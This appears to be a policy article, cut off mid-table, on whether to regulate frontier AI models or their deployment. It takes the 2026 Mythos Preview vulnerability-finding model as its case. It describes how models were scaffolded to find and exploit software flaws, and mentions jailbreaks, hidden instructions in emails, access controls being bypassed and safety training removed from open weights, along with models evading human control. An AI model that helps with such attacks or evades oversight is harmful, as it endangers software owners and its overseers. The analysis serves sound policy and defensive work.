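# Regulating frontier AI models or regulating how they are deployed: the policy debate over cyber capability

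## What a rule on AI and hacking can apply to

Some AI models can now find security flaws in a program and write working attacks on them. The same model can help a software company fix flaws in its product before an attack, or help an intruder exploit them. Policymakers in the United States and Europe disagree about whether the law should apply to the model, the product built around it, the person who uses it, or the software under attack. The disagreement became urgent on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public.

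### Models, systems and flaws

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a file of code, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey prepared with help from over 100 experts, explains that most current models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. During training, the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse customers or close their accounts, but once it publishes them, the model is open-weight and anyone can download, run and alter it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, though laws define the term differently,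 often by the amount of computation used in training.

A model alone only produces output. It needs a scaffold (some writers say harness) to run a program, open a thousand files or try again after a failure. The scaffold is the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A system consists of the model, its scaffold, and the computing budget, permissions and data that someone gives them.

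The distinction between a model and a system matters in law because different duties can apply to each. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems themselves. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision, typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, so the European Commission advises that both sets of rules apply to it. In practice, it can be hard to tell where the model ends and the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, a company whose facial recognition product drew on up to three billion images. Regulators objected to the whole product on privacy grounds, and Clearview answered that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. The company continued to operate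 in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law explain most of that outcome, as the paper acknowledges, but Clearview's defence depended on disagreement about what was being regulated.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. One of the definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls as well as in its software. An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to repair. After the maker issues a repair, or patch, the vulnerability becomes an N-day, which is publicly known and which attackers can still exploit on every machine without the patch.

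Skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or bad purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, applies the term to the cyber capabilities of advanced models in general, since an agent that detects zero-days helps society when defenders use it and endangers society when attackers do. Companies routinely hire specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses they find, which is called penetration testing. Taking the same steps without the owner's permission is hacking. A request to a model may not show whether the owner has agreed, so a model that refuses everything suspicious will also refuse many defenders.

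### One search, from training to patch

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. In the weeks before the April announcement, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in its code that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes their search, which this section follows to show where a legal rule could apply.

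Anthropic had not trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues report that its security skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unsupervised. A law that only prohibited training a model to hack would probably not have covered it. Lawmakers have looked instead to the amount of computation, or compute, in a training run as a rough sign of what the finished model may be able to do. Another advantage of compute is that few firms make the necessary chips and few cloud companies rent them out. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from late April 2026, proposes licensing training runs above a set threshold and requiring a risk assessment for access to the largest computing resources. Critics of SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed, had already objected that compute was the wrong proxy for risk.

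Training gave Anthropic a set of weights, which a thief could copy and the company could have published. A law can require the developer to guard the weights, or it can set conditions on publishing them. These rules have to be in place before the weights get out, because, as Just Security points out, nobody can withdraw them afterward.

Next came the decision on release. A government can require testing at this point and can give itself the power to hold the model back. Just Security favours such a power and argues that it leaves developers free to train, test and refine models until they want to make one broadly available. But a rule on release does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that some of the most serious future risks may come from these. Such a rule would not have applied when Anthropic's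 staff ran the OpenBSD search, before the public had heard of the model.

Controlled access is a middle option between withholding a model and publishing its weights. The developer or a cloud platform runs the model on its own machines and decides who may send it requests. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud platform began offering Mythos Preview to selected users on the day of the announcement. A rule at this stage could require identity checks or records of use. Bengio and colleagues describe developers that already block accounts they have linked to malicious actors and run classifiers, which are programs that recognise patterns of misuse. Such controls fail if outsiders get around them. Within weeks, Just Security cited reports that unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview. The controls also don't stop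 an attacker from running an open-weight model on private hardware.

The scaffold for the OpenBSD search was simple. The researchers put the software in a sealed environment with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities, ran the program to test them, and either found nothing or produced a report and a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and the researchers finally asked the model whether each report was real and worth attention. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 total and turned up several dozen other findings.

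In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort divides this kind of work into scanning, detection, triage, repair and, where wanted, exploit construction. Fort argues that the value lies in the system that joins these tasks, more than in any particular model. Fort's company sells such a system and Anthropic sells the model, so each attributes the value to its own product. Either way, a competent programmer can build a system around someone else's model, and a duty on the company that trained the model does not bind that programmer. A rule could instead bind whoever sells or operates the system, for example by requiring a person's approval before it acts on an outside network.

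When the search ends, the finder has a report of a vulnerability. Anthropic's researchers sent theirs to the people who maintain OpenBSD's code, while an intruder would have kept it secret and started work on an exploit. This is the stage at which it is easiest to distinguish a crime from a service in law, and most countries already punish unauthorised access to computers, whatever tool the intruder used.

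The last stage depends on the target. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists among the goals of vulnerability response limiting attackers' advantage over defenders and reducing the number of vulnerable copies in use as quickly as possible. OpenBSD's maintainers did patch the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues wrote on 7 April that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found so far. Part of the delay came from Anthropic, which had human specialists check the most severe reports before sending them on, to avoid overloading maintainers. Even a prompt patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it. The law can require software makers to accept reports and issue patches, and require the organisations that run the software to install them.

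In the policy debate, model-level regulation means rules that a property of the model triggers, such as its training compute or its results on a test of dangerous capabilities, and that bind whoever trains or releases it. Context-based regulation means rules that depend on how, where and by whom AI is deployed or used; a use-based rule, which attaches to the act or the user, is one kind. (A proposal known as entity-based regulation would look to the developing company as a whole, for instance to its research spending.)

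| Stage | Who acts | What a rule could require | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer, chip makers, cloud companies | A licence or a report for large training runs | Model-level |
| Weights | Developer | Protection against theft; conditions on publication | Model-level |
| Release | Developer, government testers | Tests before release; a power to delay it | Model-level |
| Access | Developer, cloud platform | Vetting of customers; monitoring of use | Either |
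| Scaffold | Anyone who builds or runs a system | Limits on permissions; human approval; logs | Context-based |
| User | Defender or intruder | No access without the owner's consent | Use-based |
| Target | Software makers and operators | Timely patches, and their installation | Ordinary security law, with or without AI |

A rule on access can be model-level or context-based, depending on what triggers it. A law that requires a developer to vet its customers because the model passed a capability threshold is model-level, while one that requires the customer to hold a licence for security testing is context-based. A single statute can also apply at several stages. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, covers companies that put general-purpose models or AI systems on the market, as well as the deployers who use those systems.

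### The announcement of April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could verify little of this at the time because most of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes of some findings so that it could later show what it had known. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged the model more capable than its predecessors but unable to attack hardened networks reliably on its own.

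Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available because it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine these safeguards on a less risky model. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers worried less about the model's ability to find complex flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into a complete attack.

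The decision was also based on a forecast by Carlini and colleagues. They noted that fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, had once raised fears of helping attackers but had since become standard for defenders. They expected the same to happen eventually with language models, but thought that attackers might gain in the short term if developers released models carelessly. A limited release was meant to let defenders repair the most important software before comparable models became widely available.

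Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The project started as an emergency measure but has since become a standing arrangement. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced a programme with three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

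The decision unsettled people who approved of it. Just Security complained that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back and no government could have stopped its release. This slightly overstates the case for Europe. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's overview, notes that Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which allows a developer to put a model on the market only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable. But the developer judges this itself, and the European Commission had no power to fine anyone over it until 2 August 2026. CMS adds that California's law on frontier models does not explicitly ban releasing a model that carries catastrophic risk.

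Before the announcement, the administration in Washington had mostly opposed regulation of AI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials signalled interest in clamping down after companies with early access warned of a threat to critical infrastructure. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and a frequent critic of such warnings, conceded that the cyber risks were "more on the real side."

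### The two questions in dispute

The policy debate is about which stage should carry the main legal duty, and whether a duty on the model reduces, increases or does not change the risk of attacks.

Choosing which stage to regulate is largely a trade-off between acting early and acting with more information. At training and release, regulators have few companies to supervise and no harm has yet occurred, but nobody knows who will use the model or for what. Once a user has picked a target, the purpose is clear, but there are far more possible offenders, many of them abroad, and authorities often act only after the break-in.

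The effect of a duty on the model depends on what attackers and defenders would otherwise have. The duty reduces risk if it buys defenders time that they use, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead may have been all defenders needed in the case of Mythos. It achieves nothing if attackers can get the same results from an open-weight model or a better scaffold. It does harm if defenders lose a tool and attackers find a substitute, and Bengio and colleagues caution that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology.

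Someone can believe that Glasswing gained valuable time and still want the heaviest duties to fall on companies that sell insecure software. Evidence that restricting a model reduces risk therefore would not settle where the main duty belongs, though most of the case for applying it to the model would disappear if restriction were shown to make attacks easier.

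## The case for regulating the model

The first full statement of this position was a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the proposed rules would bind. They were writing about the next models and did not think existing ones posed severe risks to public safety. They therefore defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Offensive cyber capability was one of their four examples. As a starting point for identifying such models, they suggested a training-compute threshold of perhaps 10²⁶ operations, possibly more than any developer had used by then. They conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute.

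Anderljung and colleagues saw value in rules for particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, but argued that these rules would miss some of the most severe risks. They grouped their reasons into three problems.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that a developer may not know what its model can do. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly with more training, but particular skills can appear abruptly (researchers dispute how real this effect is), and nobody can test for every task. After release, customers retrain the model on their own data, find better prompts and connect it to new tools, which gives it abilities the developer never examined. Mythos Preview is a partial example. Nobody trained it to hack, but Anthropic found the skill in internal tests before release. The skill also fit a trend described by the AI Security Institute, which says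 cyber performance was already improving rapidly across the field, from models that could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model they have made available. They train it to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that the model will read. A developer that does not know about a capability will not have built a safeguard for it.

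Proliferation is a problem partly because many more people could misuse a leading model than could make one. In 2023, training such a model cost tens of millions of dollars, and running it cost far less. Models also spread through publication, theft and imitation. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Rivals commonly matched a newly announced result within one to two years. The three problems make one another worse. A company might release a model without knowing that it can write exploits, and find out after criminals and hostile governments have copies.

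The white paper proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards. Regulators would learn about development through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Governments would secure compliance by means ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences. Under the initial standards, developers would assess dangerous capabilities before release, submit the model to outside experts, match the terms of release to the risk, and repeat the assessment when new information came in. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for incumbent developers, also warned that hasty regulation could make bad rules hard to change and strengthen incumbents.

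### Why hacking sharpens the argument

A few companies train frontier models, and many businesses build on them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that the developer knows more than its customers about what a model can do and has remedies they lack, such as changing the training data or teaching the model to refuse. It adds, more speculatively, that if most of the economy comes to depend on a few models, a fault in one could spread as the failure of a large bank does, and that governments regulate large banks directly because of this risk.

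This bottleneck also affects who bears the burden of regulation. Advocates of regulating the model argue that rules on developers leave everyone else free to use AI as they see fit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which sees serious objections to both approaches. Ritchie and colleagues expect most of the economic gains to come from using AI, so they think a burden on development does less damage than one on adoption. They reply to those who would regulate only uses that other industries are regulated at several stages. A drug company, for example, must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly.

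The bottleneck helps a government only if it can enforce rules on the companies in it. Ritchie and colleagues' list of leading developers includes the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they acknowledge that a company might leave the British market rather than comply with British rules. A duty on a single developer also cannot stop every route by which capabilities spread. ARI, a US advocacy group that supports stronger oversight, points to published research, open-weight releases and distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's.

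Rules on use are particularly weak against hackers. A government can tell a hospital or a power company how to deploy AI and expect to be obeyed. Anderljung and colleagues note that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are much harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical sectors. An extortion gang in a country that will not extradite its members is already breaking the law against hacking, and a further law against hacking with AI would do little to deter it. But if the gang rents an American model, the developer can cut off its access, and may be one of the few parties involved that the victim's government can give orders to.

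This reasoning fails if the gang has its own copy of the weights. *NTIA response* (2024), a submission to a US government agency by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that once weights are widely available, how a developer offers access has little effect on risk. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more telling because its author generally favours minimal regulation but calls open-weight release the strongest objection to that position. Someone who holds the weights can remove the model's safety training and train it further in the skills regulators would want to restrict. If lawmakers wait for evidence of misuse, they may be too late to control the model.

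Security researchers already withhold details of a flaw until the software's maker has had time to patch it, and Anderljung and colleagues would treat the weights of a dangerous model with similar caution. How much this achieves depends on how soon others release comparable weights. Their proposal stops short of a general ban on open weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls such a ban a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open-weight models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like any other developer.

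Lawmakers could avoid much of this if hacking ability came in a separate product, as some dangerous AI capabilities do. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow tools, such as a model that searches for toxic compounds, out of their definition because more targeted law can deal with them and their builders' intentions are easier to establish. Mythos Preview is harder to regulate this way because its security skill came with general improvements that ordinary customers want, and ARI presumes that rivals pursuing the same improvements are on a similar path. In December 2026, Rediff reported that Anthropic's global affairs chief, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, gave dual use as a reason to regulate AI and added that not every company would agree. But because coding and hacking skills overlap, a model-level rule aimed at intruders can also restrict people who only want help with their code.

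### How developers set and test a cyber threshold

A rule based on capability needs a threshold and a way to tell when a model has crossed it. Developers already set such thresholds in their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published two months before the Mythos announcement, compares four kinds. A compute threshold is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always mean more risk. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm, which nobody can yet estimate reliably. An outcome threshold is based on how much a model helps bring about a specific attack, but realistic scenarios are hard to write. Most companies use a capability threshold, which specifies something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. The Forum suggests combining methods by using compute to decide which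 models deserve attention and then comparing those models with a reference model.

Companies' thresholds mostly concern two possibilities. One is that the model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is that it can conduct an entire attack without human help. The Forum collected its members' wording as it stood in January 2026:

| Company | A cyber threshold in its policy |
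|---|---|
| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person material help to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically |
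| Microsoft ("high") | Gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high") | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |

Words such as "material", "significantly" and "meaningful" have no agreed definition, and each company decides for itself what they mean, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The Forum also notes that the policies concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally contain little about well-resourced state groups, which may be able to do the most harm. If a legislature copied the policies' language into a statute, a regulator or a court would have to make the judgements that companies now make.

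Testers often begin with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden string of text by attacking a deliberately vulnerable machine in an isolated environment. They also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Specialists probe the model by hand, and some run controlled trials that compare people using the model with people using only a search engine. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to learn the most it can do, then test it again with the safeguards in place and once more shortly before release.

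These tests can overstate the danger, since a model may have seen published solutions during training and a range usually has no defenders. They understate it when the tester supplies poor tools. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each developer builds its own scaffold. A test also stops measuring progress once models saturate it. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's documents, reports that Mythos Preview had saturated the company's capture-the-flag exercises. The Forum concludes that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that the field has not worked out which combination of tests would.

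### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and railway operators have long prepared them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could write one for offensive cyber capability.

The developer starts by claiming that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides this into claims small enough to test. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the developer must show that the model cannot help a technical person without security expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Because the developer cannot test this on a real power grid, it uses capture-the-flag tasks instead. It then measures, or asks experts to estimate, how well people at different skill levels perform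 those tasks unaided. If the non-expert with the model does as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up, the claim fails. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest attacks first, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help much with harder ones.

A poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers did not try hard to draw it out. Under the template, testers assessing the risk from the most sophisticated attackers should keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. A proper test of a model's capability therefore includes a scaffold, and this partly answers the complaint that model-level rules ignore scaffolds.

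Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways the argument could be wrong. A company rushing to release its model may pick tasks that the model does badly on. A hostile state may be able to train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that is better than anything the testers have. Some attacks may be of a kind nobody foresaw, and for these the template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. No such procedure works for published weights, so their developer would have to anticipate risks much further ahead.

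The template dates from when a developer could plausibly argue that its model lacked the skill to be dangerous. Anthropic could not have argued this for Mythos Preview, which Cheng and colleagues describe as able to build complete attack chains. It would have had to argue instead that its safeguards and limits on access made misuse sufficiently unlikely. That is harder to show, because it depends on what determined outsiders do as well as on what the model can do.

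### What "inherently dangerous" means

People who argue over whether a model is inherently dangerous may be debating quite different claims. One is that the model is a hazard whatever anyone does with it, like an unstable explosive. Critics of regulating models tend to attribute this view to their opponents. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objects to all regulation that tries to make models themselves safe instead of only regulating how people use them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to electricity and calls it incoherent to speak of suing a power company because a customer misused its product.

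On hacking, most proponents do not hold the view their critics attack, that a model can be dangerous however it is used. Anderljung and colleagues write that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on a context that its developer cannot see. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) comes closer to the criticized view when it claims that frontier capabilities can pose threats regardless of intended use, but that could mean only that somebody will use the model in a way its maker did not intend. Proponents who worry about losing control of AI come closer still. Anderljung and colleagues count the ability to evade human control as a dangerous capability, and a model with that ability could be a hazard even to a careful user.

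"Inherently dangerous" can also be a legal label. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities, so whoever carries out such an activity pays for the harm it causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. Some proponents want this for AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would apply the label to building and operating AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, with exemptions for weaker systems. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the example of nuclear power and would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap that keeps the risk insurable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers criminal liability without proof of fault and compares AI agents that escape their developers' control to chemicals that leak into a river.

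According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), strict liability assumes that someone has created a source of danger and can control it. That describes a developer hosting a model better than one that published the weights a year ago, unless the decision to publish counts as exercising control. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises another difficulty, which is that dynamite is highly dangerous but does its damage within predictable limits, while AI may not. Strict liability is also a separate policy from model-level regulation. It takes effect after the harm and requires no test or permission beforehand, so a legislature could adopt either without the other.

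Most people who would regulate models for their cyber capability mean that the capability is a source of risk, because it makes serious attacks more likely or more damaging if the wrong people can use it. This is a more modest claim than that the model itself is a hazard. The Forum, for example, treats capability as a proxy for risk. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends that policymakers treat the trend in AI cyber capabilities as a national security risk. Proponents have caused some of the confusion between the two claims. ARI writes of "genuinely dangerous AI capabilities", which a hostile reader could easily take to mean that the model itself is a hazard.

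### Licensing, testing and transparency

Supporters of model-level rules disagree about how much power to give the state. Under licensing, a developer needs the state's permission to develop or deploy a model. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to deploy a model widely to the approval of a new medicine, and a licence to develop one to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States. They saw a case for development licences because thieves can take a model before its release and because companies use models internally. But they thought licensing was justified only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and in 2023 they feared that it would overburden developers.

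Mandatory testing requires a developer to have its model examined but can still let the developer decide whether to release it. ARI wants independent evaluation before deployment and says that a developer's judgement alone should not determine whether a dangerous model is released. It cites GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated "high" for cyber risk under its own policy and then allegedly released without safeguards that some critics say the rating required.

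Transparency rules require companies to disclose information but leave the testing and the decision to them. Ritchie and colleagues would require companies to be transparent, avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, and protect models from theft, but would let them choose how to comply. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

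The arguments for regulating models do not all support the same measure. If developers may not know what their models can do, testing is the obvious remedy. If published weights cannot be recalled, someone needs the power to stop publication, which a disclosure rule does not provide. The danger of theft calls for a duty to guard the weights, which a government could impose without taking a view on release.

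### The objection that capability is not harm

Proponents accept that a model's ability to write an exploit is not itself a break-in, and that the exploit may convince a software maker to issue a patch. Anderljung and colleagues even thought that automated discovery of vulnerabilities might ultimately help defenders more than attackers. But proponents argue that by the time a bad purpose becomes visible, the attack may be over and the weights copied. They point to the American programme on dangerous pathogens and toxins, which requires most people who possess them to register with the government and accept inspections even if no outbreak has occurred.

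The comparison with dangerous pathogens is limited, because few people need one for their daily work, while every software company needs to find the flaws in its own code. That is a reason to vary the response, and the proposals generally do. Anderljung and colleagues allow for unrestricted release, release under safeguards, or no release at all. The Forum's members use a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny or stronger protection and, in some cases, restrictions on development or release.

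A well-chosen threshold can also track actual harm more closely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it, and notes that an attacker needs to do both. Much defensive work involves only finding vulnerabilities. After gathering about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. A threshold based on exploit development would therefore cover the models that most worry proponents of regulation, while restricting fewer tools that only find vulnerabilities. Penetration testers would still need access to the covered models because their work includes writing exploits.

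## The case for regulating use and deployment

Supporters of context-based regulation often start from *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that nobody can tell whether a model's output is harmful without knowing how and where someone will use it. A model rarely has that information, so they conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model.

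Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a link or attachment that steals a password or installs malicious software. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of these emails resembles that of legitimate ones, which also mention urgent deadlines and ask people to open files. The danger is in the link or attachment, which the attacker never shows the model, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Mail scanners and lists of malicious web addresses are a better defence because they check the links and attachments.

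Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to get a model to write a persuasive email.

### One request, two users

Much security work can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a public program that reads messages from the network. They ask whether a malformed message could make the program write to the wrong part of memory, and they request a sample message that triggers the fault. The program's maintainers routinely need such a sample to confirm that the flaw is real and later to check that their repair worked. An intruder could use the same sample as the first piece of an exploit against any machine that runs the program.

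A maintainer and an intruder can send a model the same request, word for word. The requests differ in who sent them, whether the owners of the affected machines have agreed to a test, and what the sender does with the answer. An intruder can lie if questioned about any of this. A model that refuses such requests obstructs the maintainer, while one that answers them all helps the intruder. A developer can check its customers' identities, but that means relying on information gathered outside the model.

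Attackers can also divide an operation into harmless-looking parts. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by Columbia University's Knight Institute, describes an attacker who uses AI to scan social media profiles, choose targets, write to them and exploit the passwords they give away. Only the attacker's own software shows how the steps fit together. They reject the remedy of giving the model more information about its users. That would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs, and would give thieves another way to reach private data.

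Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally said the same of sexual images made without the subject's consent, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the subject consented. They still thought refusing all such images was worthwhile, because it burdens honest users far less than refusing all emails would. The same reasoning could support a model that looks for flaws but refuses to build finished attacks, though much of the burden would fall on penetration testers.

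The argument is also weaker for an agent that carries out the attack itself. An agent moving through a hospital's network gets much more evidence about its target than a model that writes a single email, though it may still have to rely on the user's claim that the hospital agreed to the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has more information than a model judging a single request, and an actual attack can provide evidence of intent. They also wanted outside testers to build the most capable attack tools possible, to give defenders early warning. A developer has little reason to do this well, because it might have to admit to knowingly releasing a model useful for hacking.

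### From misuse to resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. It predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to change how they work. Its authors later acknowledged that this slow adoption offers no reassurance about hacking, since attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their view of misuse depends instead on the claims that AI often helps defenders more than attackers and that society can prepare for the attacks that remain.

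They call this preparation resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. It includes strengthening defences, setting up early warning systems and requiring reports of incidents. The 2025 essay favours regulating the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. It argues that a developer cannot manage the risks of every deployment because it cannot foresee them all. It also argues that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that requiring a licence to develop AI raises this problem in a way that paying for better defences does not.

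A month after the Mythos announcement, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) applied the argument to cyber risk in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable abilities justified extraordinary rules on what companies could release. In their view, an intervention is extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Requiring a licence to release models would restrict toolmakers because of crimes their customers might commit, even if a legislature passed the requirement in the usual way. Voluntary testing before release has few of these features, and Narayanan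 and Kapoor accept that it could give defenders time.

One essay making this case cites two earlier attempts to control digital technology. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, so lawmakers replaced a rule about information with a rule about its use. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. But the essay also notes that Americans accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, so not all of its historical examples favour restraint.

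### The precedent of fuzzing

The closest historical parallel to Mythos in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is the fuzzer, an automated testing tool. They group fuzzers with symbolic execution engines, which work out what inputs would send a program down each path in its code. They write that both have been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities for years, in the sense that they work at a scale no person can match. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing and partly because the security industry paid for much of the tools' development. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools for open-source software. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should require extraordinary measures if society absorbed that change without restricting the tools.

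Anthropic drew the same parallel and still withheld Mythos Preview, so the disagreement is about the transition. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan find it plausible that government action would have reduced the harm.

Fuzzing also differs technically from what Mythos Preview does, because after a fuzzer crashes a program, a specialist still has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview went further in its tests and took full control of ten fully patched programs. *Mythos*, from the security-tool vendor Semgrep, calls fuzzing the only comparable capability in recent memory but regards producing exploits on this scale as new. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts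 that AI will eventually favour defenders in finding vulnerabilities but mostly favour attackers in exploiting them. The history of fuzzing, though good evidence about tools that find flaws, is therefore much weaker evidence about tools that turn flaws into attacks.

### What context-based regulation would consist of

Most of the instruments already exist in some form, and most would be useful if nobody had invented AI.

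| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime law | Anyone who breaks into a computer without permission | After an attack or attempt; beforehand only by deterrence |
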